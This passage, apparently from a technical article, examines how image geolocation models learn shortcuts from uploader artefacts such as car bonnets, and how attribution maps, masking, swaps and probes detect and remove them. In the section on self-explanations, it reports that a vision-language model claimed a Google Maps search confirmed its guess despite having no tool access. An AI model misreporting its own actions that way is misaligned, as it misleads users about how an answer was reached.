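Photos by the same uploader tend to be right or wrong together. If a model recognises a bonnet, it may get all 100 of that driver's test photos right, and if the bonnet misleads it, it may get all 100 wrong. The 100 photos then provide little more information than one. A standard formula for data in equal groups gives the number of independent photos that would be equally informative:

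effective size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of test photos and *m* is the number per uploader. The correlation *ρ* measures how similar the results are for photos by the same uploader. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different uploaders, and 1 if the model gets either all or none of each uploader's photos right.

Suppose a test has 10,000 images from 100 uploaders and *ρ* is 0.5. Each uploader supplies 100 images, so the effective size is

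10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 198.

If the model gets 60% of the images right, a calculation that treats the images as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1 percentage point. With an effective sample size of 198, the margin is about 7 points. A difference of 3 points between two models would look conclusive by the first calculation, but could easily be due to which 100 people were in the test.

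Adding more photos by the same people barely increases the effective size. With 100 uploaders and *ρ* at 0.5, it cannot exceed 100 / 0.5 = 200, even with a million images. The same 10,000 images from 200 uploaders would have an effective size of 392. Unequal contributions reduce the effective size further, because photos from a few accounts then determine much of the result.

Jiang and colleagues used a bootstrap to avoid estimating *ρ*. They drew uploaders at random, with replacement, kept all the photos of each one they drew and recalculated the accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For PLONK's country accuracy on the sample of 5,000 images, the interval ran from 69.7% to 77.4%. A sample of only about 500 independent photos would give an interval of the same width.

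The intervals for the uploader gap show the same limit. PLONK's gap was 26.8 points on the 5,000 images, with an interval 8.0 points wide, and 26.6 points on the full 126,972 images, with an interval 7.6 points wide. If the photos had been independent, 25 times as many would have made the interval about five times narrower. The gap is still far larger than its uncertainty, but without more uploaders it could be impossible to distinguish a smaller gap from zero, such as one that remains after a partly successful attempt to remove the shortcut.

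## Finding and testing the cue a model uses

An uploader gap doesn't show which artefact a model relies on. To find out, researchers often start with an attribution map, an image showing the estimated contribution of each region to a prediction. They then change the suspected region and check whether the prediction changes.

### What an attribution map measures

One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the model's score for a class among the image's pixels by working backwards through the network. At each neuron, it divides that neuron's score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a score of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the class score.

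Gradient-based maps instead show how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and they can look quite different from LRP maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on networks that play the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball, whereas the gradients were strongest around it, where moving the ball would have changed the score most.

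The same study used a measure that would also suit car bonnets:

relative relevance = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object).

A bonnet that fills 15% of a photo and receives 45% of the relevance has a value of 3, or three times the photo's average relevance per pixel.

### The source tag on the horse photos

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photos for testing whether models recognise 20 kinds of object. The photos came from an automatic search of Flickr, and those of horses very often had a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

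Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network pretrained on ImageNet with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of texture. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher classifier. The network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's were strongest in the lower left corner, where some photos had a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left, and the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

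The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photo. The Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher classifier classified the picture as a horse.

A copyright mark normally belongs to whoever published the photo, so the tag is probably an uploader artefact. Most likely, one or a few accounts posted many horse photos and marked them all.

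Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest why only the Fisher classifier relied on the tag. It divided each photo into areas and described each one separately, so a mark in a fixed corner was easy to use. The network had already learned from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and a type of horse. But neural networks can also use the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network trained to separate these horse photos from ImageNet pictures. Its maps highlighted the watermarks, and it also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

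### Clustering the maps

Nobody can study the maps for a whole dataset one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
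4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge which groups are clearly separate, and look at examples from each.

The Fisher classifier's maps for the horse class formed four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photos and one in wide ones.

Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. Some aeroplane maps were strongest along the edges of the image. The researchers had made the photos square by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually produced plain blue strips in aeroplane photos. The network had learned to use these strips, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

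In a street-level collection, one group of maps for a country might show high relevance along the bottom edge. If most photos in that group came from one account, the car's bonnet would be the most likely cue. Grouping the maps works best for cues that stay in the same part of the frame, such as obstructions. A metadata trace covers the whole photo and may not produce a recognisable group.

### Shortcut groups

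Someone still has to decide which clusters are shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that clustering also provides no statistical test for the dataset as a whole. It instead compares the model's maps with those of another model that predicts a suspected attribute, such as the hospital. But this method combines the results for the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

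An overlapping team removed this limitation in August 2026. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare the maps image by image, using three networks of the same type:

- The audited model is the one under suspicion.
- The attribute model predicts the suspected attribute.
- The reference model does the same task as the audited model, but its training data are balanced so that the attribute says little about the answer.

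For every image, the method divides each network's map into a grid and ranks the cells by relevance. Call the rankings *u* for the audited model, *v* for the attribute model and *w* for the reference model. The shortcut score measures how far *u* and *v* agree in ways that *w* does not explain:

shortcut score = correlation of (*u* − the part of *u* predictable from *w*) with (*v* − the part of *v* predictable from *w*).

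Swapping *v* and *w* gives a task score, which measures what the audited and reference models share. Each cell adds to or subtracts from these correlations, so every image gets one map of shortcut contributions and one of task contributions. Non-negative matrix factorisation then breaks each pair of maps into a mixture of eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups.

The researchers tested the method on five datasets, after deliberately giving the training data a strong bias. They used half of the test images to estimate how error-prone each group was, then selected the riskiest 20% of the other half. A random selection would contain about 20% of the errors. The last two columns show the percentage that the method found, for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches:

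| Dataset | Task | Suspected attribute | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 59.3 | 63.5 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 40.2 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 73.8 | 48.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue | Medical centre | 46.2 | 43.4 |
| ISIC2019 | Melanoma | Source collection | 31.5 | 40.2 |

In one CelebA group, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical portraits, most of which showed blond men. Individual selections are less stable than these totals suggest, since two separately trained sets of models shared only 26% to 53% of their selected images.

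The medical centre and the source collection are the attributes most like an uploader, and they gave the weakest results for the vision transformer. Achara and colleagues note that such sources may differ in staining, scanner, colour and resolution, which affect the whole image and are hard to locate on a map. They also warn against treating the maps as proof of cause. A cell can count towards the shortcut score if the audited and attribute models both rank it unusually high or both rank it unusually low.

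The method would also be difficult to use on uploaders because its reference model requires training data in which uploader and country are roughly unrelated, but most uploaders take nearly all their photos in one country.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Shortcut groups also require someone to name the suspected attribute. Developers can sometimes anticipate it. For example, Haas and colleagues included the month in some of the captions they used to train their Street View encoder, so that the model would not simply learn to associate snow with polar latitudes. But someone checking a model built by others may not know what to look for.

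In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. Some networks relied on an artificial artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background), and others did not. To confirm this, they added the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the associated class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

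Attribution maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. For the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. The maps were unreliable for background blur even when the researchers knew what to look for, and metadata traces are probably at least as difficult to detect this way.

They also gave false alarms. When networks that ignored the tag received images containing it, their maps still had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map. A bright region over a bonnet is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model uses the bonnet, since a map may highlight a conspicuous object that had little effect on the prediction.

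Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible artefacts, participants did not clearly reject the models that relied on an artefact, whichever explanation they saw. With a warning, they clearly rejected them only when the explanation measured the model's sensitivity to a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes. Attribution maps made people slightly more cautious, with a median rating for models with a shortcut of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 among people who saw only the predictions.

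Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain useful information, though often not in a form that people can see. They also criticised the similarity measures, on which random-noise maps scored above 0.96. Their own test replaced the human judge with a classifier. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without on pictures of simple shapes, and the classifier had to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. Given attribution maps from networks it had not seen before, the classifier was 80% accurate when the artefact was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, where chance is 50%. For the square, it was 84% accurate even on images of the affected class without the square.

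Adebayo and colleagues' results fit this reply better than their conclusion suggests. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four mapping methods gave a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between networks with and without the shortcut. By their rule of thumb, that is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. A person looking at one model's maps would have had nothing to compare them with. Most people who check a real model would have the same problem, because training such a classifier takes many networks already known to have the shortcut.

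The aeroplane padding is a more practical counterexample because nobody suspected it until clustering the maps revealed it. Geolocation also avoids one of the hardest conditions in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the person sees no image with the artefact, because the uploader's photos are usually in the collection. Anyone who has the account names can compare the average map for each account.

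A third approach is to look for predictions with unusual attributions. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies this to models that take both images and text. Adding a line that began with "Site:" raised the text's average share of the attribution from 41.2% to 72.9%. At one setting, the method detected 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. However, its reference data included four examples of each shortcut. The approach also assumes that relying on the shortcut is unusual. If one driver took most of a country's photos, a prediction based on that driver's bonnet would look normal for the country.

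### Hiding the bonnet or showing nothing else

Once there is a suspect, an intervention provides stronger evidence than a map, because it changes the photo or the model and measures what happens. The simplest is to hide the suspected region:

1. Outline the bonnet in each test photo, by hand or with a segmentation model, which divides an image into objects.
2. Cover it with a plain colour, blur it or fill it with generated road.
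3. Measure the change in the model's accuracy and in the probability of the correct country.
4. Repeat this with an equally large patch elsewhere in the photo.

If the model relies on the bonnet, hiding it should reduce accuracy more than hiding the other patch, at least in photos by familiar uploaders.

The comparison patch is essential because any unnatural edit can make a model perform worse. Achara and colleagues covered an eighth of each image in their datasets. For ResNet-50 on the skin photos of ISIC2019, covering random cells widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for the cells with the largest task contributions and 2.2 points for those with the largest shortcut contributions. If the cover follows the outline of the bonnet, the model can still recognise its shape. A rectangle of the same size in every photo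 prevents this, but it also hides some of the road.

Hiding the bonnet may also have little effect because other artefacts lead to the same answer. Suppose Kenya and one other country are equally likely at first, the bonnet multiplies the odds of Kenya by 30, and a compression trace multiplies them by 40. If the model treats the cues as independent evidence, the odds are 1,200 to 1 with both, a probability of 99.9%. With the bonnet hidden, they are 40 to 1, or 97.6%. The probability falls by only about 2 percentage points, although the bonnet alone would give 96.8%. The natural logarithm of the odds shows the change more clearly, falling from 7.1 to 3.7. A test that records only whether the answer changed can therefore miss a strong shortcut.

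The opposite test blanks out everything in the photo except the bonnet. Suppose the test photos are divided equally among ten countries, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. If the model is right for 60% of familiar uploaders' bonnets, it can often identify the country from the bonnet alone. That doesn't prove it recognised the uploaders, because a bonnet can also contain regional evidence, such as a type of car that is common in one country or a reflection of the surroundings. If accuracy on new uploaders' bonnets is 25%, regional evidence probably accounts for about 15 of the 50 percentage points above chance, and familiarity with the uploader for the other 35.

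A model may still make little use of the bonnet when the full scene is visible. A nearly blank photo is also very unlike the training data, and the model might answer Kenya whenever it receives one. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on completely blank photos, and on blank photos with an unrelated object where the bonnet would be.

### Pasting one uploader's bonnet into another's photo

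A swap tests whether the bonnet can change the answer while the scenery stays the same. It imitates what would happen if the Kenyan driver sold the red car to someone in Zambia:

1. Choose photos from Zambia that the model does not already place in Kenya.
2. Replace the bonnet in each photo with the red one, matching its usual size and position.
3. Make a second version with the bonnet of another uploader who has no connection with Kenya, edited in the same way.
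4. Compare how many photos of each version the model places in Kenya.

The effect of the red bonnet is then

share placed in Kenya with the red bonnet − share placed in Kenya with the other bonnet.

If the shares are 40% and 5%, the red bonnet accounts for 35 percentage points. Testing a third version of the photo, with a bonnet pasted in from another of the same uploader's frames, would show how much the editing itself disrupts the model's predictions. The researchers can then reverse the swap, putting Zambian bonnets into the Kenyan driver's photos.

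Adding the horse tag to the sports car was a swap of this kind, and Adebayo and colleagues used a similar swap to confirm which networks had a shortcut. Both involved marks that are easy to add convincingly. A bonnet is harder to add because its lighting, reflections and perspective have to match the new scene. A visible seam could confuse the model, but it should do so about equally with both bonnets.

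The second bonnet doesn't control for traces of the Kenyan driver's camera, which are also in the patch cut from that driver's photo. The model may be responding to them instead of the bonnet's colour or shape. Recompressing all the edited photos in the same way would reduce this difference but might not remove it. Pasting in a patch of bare road from the Kenyan driver's photos would be a better check. If that also moves predictions to Kenya, the model is responding to something besides the bonnet, which could be the camera traces or the look of the road itself.

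Even if no predictions change, the model may still use the bonnet, since the scenery and the original camera traces could outweigh it. The change in the odds of Kenya is again more informative than the final answer. For a model that outputs coordinates, the equivalent measure is how far its guesses move towards the Kenyan driver's usual area.

### Naming the uploader from the model's features

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular piece of information from a model's internal features. To test whether those features identify the uploader, researchers would freeze the geolocation model, collect its feature vector for each photo and train a linear classifier to predict the account. They would then test the classifier on photos from trips that were not in its training data. With 100 equally active uploaders, random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

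A probe's high accuracy at identifying uploaders could still be misleading, because the place often reveals the uploader. If only one account covers Nairobi, a probe can identify the account from the city's streets. A fairer test uses areas where several uploaders drove the same roads, so that the scenery doesn't identify the account. It also helps to run the probe on the encoder from before geolocation training, because equally high accuracy there would mean that the training did not add the information.

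Even in a fair test, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as with camera traces. Suppose a model's vector is two numbers, *s* for the scenery and *a* for the account, and its score for Kenya is 2 × *s* + 0 × *a*. A probe can recover the account perfectly from *a*, but changing *a* doesn't change the score.

One way to test whether the model uses the information is to remove it from the vector. If *d* is a direction of length 1 that the probe uses to recognise an account, then

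new vector = old vector − (old vector · *d*) × *d*

removes everything along that direction. If predictions for that account's photos get much worse, and removing random directions does little harm, the model was probably using something along *d*. But *d* may also contain information about the places where the uploader drives, so the loss could come from regional evidence. If nothing changes, the model may have another copy of the information elsewhere in the vector.

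Changing the features inside a network also avoids putting unnatural patches into the photo. Achara and colleagues used their maps to weaken features in shortcut regions and strengthen those in task regions. For the vision transformer on chest X-rays, this narrowed the gap between subgroups from 36.9 to about 24 percentage points and raised accuracy by 3.2 points. When they weakened features in randomly shuffled places, the gap stayed the same and accuracy fell by 1.0 point. The locations on the maps therefore mattered, but the altered features may be as unlike the later layers' usual inputs as a grey patch is unlike the photos the network was trained on.

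### Why an important region need not be an artefact

Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, trained ResNet-50 to identify the country in street-level images, using 100,000 images from OpenStreetView-5M divided equally among France, India and Japan. The model's accuracy on the test set was 87.42%. They applied two tests to it: deletion, which hides regions of an image, and insertion, which shows only the same regions.

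They then looked for the objects behind the predictions in another 600 images. The method keeps the brightest parts of an attribution map and uses a segmentation model to divide them into object-like pieces. Each piece gets a score based on how much of it lies in a bright area, its average brightness and the brightness at its centre. The highest-scoring pieces become rectangular crops, which include vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings.

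The researchers also made random crops of similar size, ten times per image, as a comparison. Hiding the selected crops lowered accuracy more than hiding random ones, and showing only the selected crops preserved more accuracy. This held for all four attribution methods and all three segmentation models they tried, though the size of the difference varied. One segmentation model did poorly in the deletion test, possibly because it produced few pieces and so covered less of the image.

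The experiment provides good evidence that the maps found regions that affect the predictions, but it doesn't show whether those regions are legitimate clues to location. A red car bonnet that perfectly identified one Indian driver would pass both tests, because hiding it would make the model's predictions worse and showing it alone would be enough for the model to predict the location. The vehicles in the crops could be local traffic or could include parts of the camera car.

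The high test accuracy does not settle the question either. The model was about as accurate on its training images (88%) as on the test images, so it had not simply memorised individual photos. But Durrieu and colleagues do not describe keeping the uploaders in the training and test sets separate, so recognising cars from the training images may have helped the model.

No test on a single photo can show whether a cue follows the uploader or the place. One solution is to repeat the deletion test on photos by held-out uploaders. These figures, which are invented, show the drop in accuracy when each region is hidden:

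| Region hidden | Familiar uploaders | New uploaders |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnet | 12 points | 1 point |
| Utility poles | 8 points | 7 points |

The bonnet helps the model almost only when it has seen the uploader's photos before, as an uploader artefact would. The poles also help with photos from new uploaders, so they are probably a regional cue. One part of an image can contain both kinds of evidence. If hiding the dashboard lowered the model's score by 10 points for familiar uploaders and 4 for new ones, the position of the steering wheel might explain the smaller drop.

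An attribution map may correctly identify the part of an image a model uses without revealing the cue. If the map highlights the sky, the model could be using the local weather, the way the camera renders blue or a fault in stitching the panorama. To distinguish these, researchers would have to change one property at a time, for instance by shifting the sky's colour without altering the clouds.

### Whether a model can explain its own guess

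Asking a vision-language model to explain its reasons would be much easier than running any of these tests, if its explanations were reliable. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with those of three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. The experts wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. A language model judged how well each point in a vision-language model's explanation matched the points in an expert's. The score, out of 100, is higher when an explanation includes more of the expert's points and fewer others.

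Experts scored 57 on average when compared with one another. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44, and four smaller open-weight models scored between 22 and 29. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18, so a plausible explanation requires little evidence from the image. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The quality of the models' explanations did not closely follow their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations scored 43, almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but it got the country right in 91% of scenes, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. In one scene, Gemini reported Cyrillic letters on a blurry bus stop and said that a Google Maps search had confirmed the location. It had no access to Google Maps or any other tool, though the photo was indeed from Ukraine. Talreja and colleagues found that models tended to state a conclusion before listing features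 that supported it, and that they mostly mentioned large features and missed small ones, such as distant snow poles.

These results are a reason to distrust the explanations, but the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the stated reasons produced the answer. A model that recognised the camera car but wrote about vegetation could score well if the expert had also mentioned vegetation, while one that correctly reported using an odd compression pattern would probably score badly. Experts often choose different evidence too, which is why they scored only 57 against one another. Some of their explanations mention the Street View car or the camera quality, so such cues do not count as mistakes in the benchmark.

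Pasting in the car bonnet would test more directly whether a model's explanation includes the cues it used. If the bonnet changes the answer from Zambia to Kenya, an accurate explanation should include the car. If the new explanation lists only the soil and the trees, which are the same in both versions, it omits the cue that changed the answer.

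## Removing the artefact from the images and the sample

Developers who suspect that a geolocation model relies on car bonnets can edit the bonnets out of the photos, or change the selection of photos so that no single bonnet is common. Editing only helps with artefacts that someone can locate in the frame. Changing the selection can also reduce the effect of an uploader's camera traces, because a smaller share of the photos carries them.

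### Cropping every photo

The simplest edit is to crop the same strip from every photo. Suppose that in 95% of photos any bonnet stays within the bottom quarter of the frame. Developers could discard the other 5% and crop the bottom quarter from the rest, which would remove every bonnet without outlining any. They would also lose a quarter of the view in photos without a bonnet, including the stretch of road where the markings appear largest. Cropping a strip from the top would remove helmet rims, but also overhead wires and the tops of utility poles.

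Developers have to crop the same strip from every photo. If they crop each photo just above its own bonnet and then rescale it, the horizon ends up closest to the bottom edge in photos that had the tallest bonnets, and a model can learn from the horizon's position instead. Cropping the same strip still leaves the effects of mounting height and the camera traces.

Cropping out the bonnet also removes real evidence of location, such as a type or colour of car that is more common in one country.

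### Finding the camera vehicle

Covering only the bonnet keeps more of the road, but requires a segmentation model to find the bonnet. *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes* (Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues, 2017) provides suitable training data. Professional annotators outlined objects from 66 categories in 25,000 street-level images, taking about 94 minutes per image. The categories include "ego-vehicle", the vehicle that carries the camera, and "car-mount". Neither name obviously covers the rim of a rider's own helmet.

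Researchers usually score segmentation by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both the predicted and the true outline / area in either.

The winner of a 2017 contest on these images had an average IoU of 52.4% over the scored categories. A later model, OneFormer, reached 67.4%, according to *Street design and driving behavior* (2025). Neither figure measures how well the model finds a bonnet, because Neuhold and colleagues put the camera vehicle and its mount in a group called "void", which their benchmark ignored in both training and scoring.

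A bonnet is large and stays in the same part of the frame, so a model trained to find it probably does better than these averages. Small, rare objects lower the averages. They are also difficult to segment in the street panoramas studied in *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (Bıçakçı, 2026), where a combination of four networks led a public contest in October 2026 with an average IoU of 61.5%.

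But Neuhold and colleagues also removed images in which the bonnet, the mount or the wipers dominated the frame, so their dataset contains few of the photos that most need a mask. An unusual viewpoint can also make segmentation less accurate. *TrackletMapper* (2022) reports that a model trained on this dataset had an average IoU of 62.9% on its test images but 30.4% on scenes that a robot recorded in pedestrian areas. Photos from a helmet or a bicycle might be similarly difficult.

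Small errors matter because a model can learn from whatever the mask misses. Suppose a red bonnet fills 15% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels, and the mask covers 90% of the bonnet and nothing else. The IoU is then 90%, an excellent score, but about 750 red pixels remain visible. Lim and colleagues found that a patch of nine pixels was enough to create a shortcut. Extending every mask a little beyond the predicted edge would help, but would also hide some of the road.

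### When the outline identifies the bonnet

Even a perfect mask can preserve the shortcut. The red bonnet appears in 30% of photos from country A and 1% of those from country B. If developers cover it exactly with grey, a rule that answers A when it finds a grey shape with that outline, and B otherwise, is right 64.5% of the time, the same as the bonnet-only rule.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this problem class information leakage. If a developer sets the removed pixels to a reserved value, the image reveals the mask, and a classifier retrained on such images can infer the class from the position of the missing pixels alone. Networks can also respond to masks without retraining. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks seemed to base their answers on the masking pattern instead of the visible parts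 of the photo.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of a mask's outline from that of the missing pixels. They masked the main object in ImageNet photos along its outline and measured how often ResNet-50 still named it correctly. They then cut each mask into four pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner, so that the covered area stayed the same size but its shape no longer matched the object. The comparison showed that the outline helped the network recognise objects with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks. Training with grey patches made the network much more robust to missing pixels, but the network still used the outline for some classes.

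Their own method, layer masking, runs the network only on the visible part of the photo. At each layer, it fills a narrow band inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring values, so that no sharp edge appears. ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each image missing, and it relied less on the outline. The researchers did not train networks on images masked this way, so a network might still learn to use any remaining traces of the outline.

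A common crop avoids the problem because the missing area is the same in every photo. Exchanging masks between photos keeps more of the view, but the details matter. Suppose developers cover each photo's own bonnet and also add the mask of another photo, chosen at random from both countries. The red bonnet's outline comes from 15.5% of all photos, so it now appears in

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.155 = 40.9% of photos from A and

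0.01 + 0.99 × 0.155 = 16.3% of photos from B.

The outline-only rule is still right 62.3% of the time, hardly less than before. The exchange works if it is two-way, with developers pairing each photo from A with a random photo from B and applying both masks to each photo. The grey area is then identical within every pair, so it gives no clue to the country, and the rule's accuracy falls to 50%. With 100 countries, a balanced group would need one photo from each and 100 masks on every photo. The combined masks would hide about as much as a common crop, which is simpler.

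### Adding the artefact as well as removing it

Another way to break the link is to paste the bonnet into photos that lack it. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) tested this idea on a model that had to tell runways from streets. The model relied on aeroplanes, and removing them from runway photos changed its answer 50.7% of the time. The researchers added an altered copy of every photo, covering the aeroplane with a grey box if there was one and pasting in an aeroplane if there wasn't.

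They then tested the retrained model on photos weighted so that aeroplanes no longer helped it. Average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the correct photos above the others, rose from 48.9% to 83.2%. On the original mix of photos, it fell from 95.0% to 92.8%.

The same edit would put the red bonnet in half of the photos from both countries, so the bonnet would no longer predict either. But the grey covers would appear in 15% of the photos from A and 0.5% of those from B, and a rule based on them would be right about 57% of the time. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that grey boxes inherit the original correlation when an edit can't change the correct answer. Their good result suggests a method can work well without fully removing this problem. They tested on unedited photos, where learning about grey boxes could not help a model.

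Rough outlines of the artefact may be enough. In another test, the task was to recognise malignant skin lesions, and the shortcut was a brightly coloured sticker on some photos. The researchers had no outlines of the stickers, so they found them by grouping similar pixels. Their method raised average precision on balanced data from 71.0% to 76.4%, although they had to include edited photos in the test because too few malignant lesions had stickers.

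### Filling the gap with generated content

An inpainting model replaces the bonnet with generated road, leaving no grey shape. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) inpainted removed objects because filling the regions with a constant colour makes photos unlike ordinary ones. It left out photos in which the removed region was too large for a realistic result. *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) removed an object only if its largest instance covered less than 10% of the image, since larger gaps left the picture heavily distorted. Many bonnets cover more than that, but newer image generators can probably fill such gaps more convincingly.

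A generated fill can look realistic and still be wrong. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a generator may redraw the hidden object if that is the most likely way to complete the picture, as with a dog's snout. A generator trained on dashcam photos could similarly draw another bonnet. If it draws road instead, the markings will be made up, and a yellow line in a country that uses white ones would be a false regional cue.

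Generated areas may also have a distinctive texture. If that texture appears in 30% of the photos from A and 1% of those from B, it is as good a shortcut as the grey shape. Developers could fill the same area in every photo, but they would lose as much real scenery as with a crop.

### The blur test on OpenStreetView-5M

Astruc and colleagues tried blurring the coordinates visible in fewer than 5% of their images. They shrank the images to 224 × 224 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur with a width of 2 to the bottom 14 rows. Blurring only the test images gave slightly better results than no blur, while blurring both the training and test images gave worse results. The researchers describe the differences as small and inconclusive, and infer that the network could not read the coordinates and that the bottom rows contain no critical geographic information.

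The test gives little evidence about bonnets. The 14 blurred rows are about 6% of the image's height, whereas a bonnet that reaches a fifth of the way up fills 45 rows, so 31 of them stayed sharp. Blur also preserves colour, because it averages each pixel with its neighbours, and inside a red bonnet the neighbours are red too. A narrow blur softens the outline by a few pixels, which leaves the shape easy to recognise. Balasubramanian and Feizi note more generally that a model may rely heavily on a region even if blurring it has no effect on the model.

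Another problem is that nearly all the test photos come from uploaders who also appear in the training set, so removing a useful uploader artefact should lower the score, just as removing a regional cue would. It would be more informative to cover the bottom quarter of every photo with a plain colour, retrain the model and check whether the uploader gap narrows.

A stronger blur would hide more of the bonnet's shape but not its colour, and Stojnić and colleagues found that blur had little effect on camera traces.

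### Masking experiments with birds and robots

The clearest measurements of masking come from bird photos. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained networks to recognise 200 species from 5,994 photos. They tested the networks on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows the same species on replaced backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to separate each bird from its surroundings. Early masking blanked out the background before the photo entered the network. Late masking let the network process the whole photo, then removed the features at background positions after the last stage.

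The table shows the percentage of Waterbirds photos that each network classified correctly. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. In a frozen network, only the final classifier learned from the bird photos.

| Masking | ConvNeXt, frozen | ConvNeXt, fully trained | Vision transformer, frozen | Vision transformer, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 77 | 68 |
| Early | 80 | 87 | 87 | 89 |
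| Late | 78 | 78 | 77 | 75 |

Early masking gave the best results in all four cases. Late masking did not help the frozen transformer, probably because a transformer mixes information from all parts of the image, so the features at the bird's position already contained some of the background. This is a reason to remove bonnets from the photo itself rather than from the network's later features.

The mask is needed both in training and when people use the model. The frozen ConvNeXt was right for 66% of the photos without masks, 69% with masks only in the test photos, 67% with masks only in training and 80% with both. Masking lowered its accuracy on the original backgrounds from 88.0% to 85.7%, but slightly raised the fully trained version's, from 89.6% to 90.3%.

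These results probably overstate how well masking would work on uploader artefacts. Early masking leaves the bird's silhouette, which is legitimate evidence of its species, but masking a bonnet leaves the outline of the artefact itself, which a model could still use as a shortcut.

Work on robots from July 2026 avoids outlines altogether. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, used masks to guide what a model attends to and left its input images unchanged. A small network marks the parts of each image that matter for a task, such as the robot and the mug it has to pick up. During training, an additional loss penalises the robot's model when its attention differs from this mask:

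total loss = error in the robot's actions + *λ* × difference between attention and mask,

where *λ* sets how much the mask counts. After training, the robot works without masks.

The researchers tested four models on eight simulated tasks, with and without three to five irrelevant objects on the table. The average success rate of one model, π0.5, rose from 41% to 71% with these distractors and from 83% to 88% without them. On five tasks with a real robot, its success rate with distractions, such as unfamiliar socks or an open cabinet door, rose from 27% to 53%.

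A geolocation model with the same kind of attention could be penalised for attending to the bonnet. Users could then submit ordinary photos, with no grey shape to reveal where the bonnet was. But the simulated distractors were new to the robot, so the test measured whether they confused it, not whether it had learned to use them as a shortcut. A region that receives little attention can also still influence the model, so the bonnet would need a direct test, such as pasting it into photos from another country.

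### Limiting what one uploader contributes

A cap sets the maximum number of photos that developers keep from any one uploader. Suppose A has 100,000 photos, 30,000 of them by the driver of the red car, and none of the other uploaders in A exceeds the cap. For the bonnet's share to fall from 30% to 3%, the driver must keep *k* photos, where

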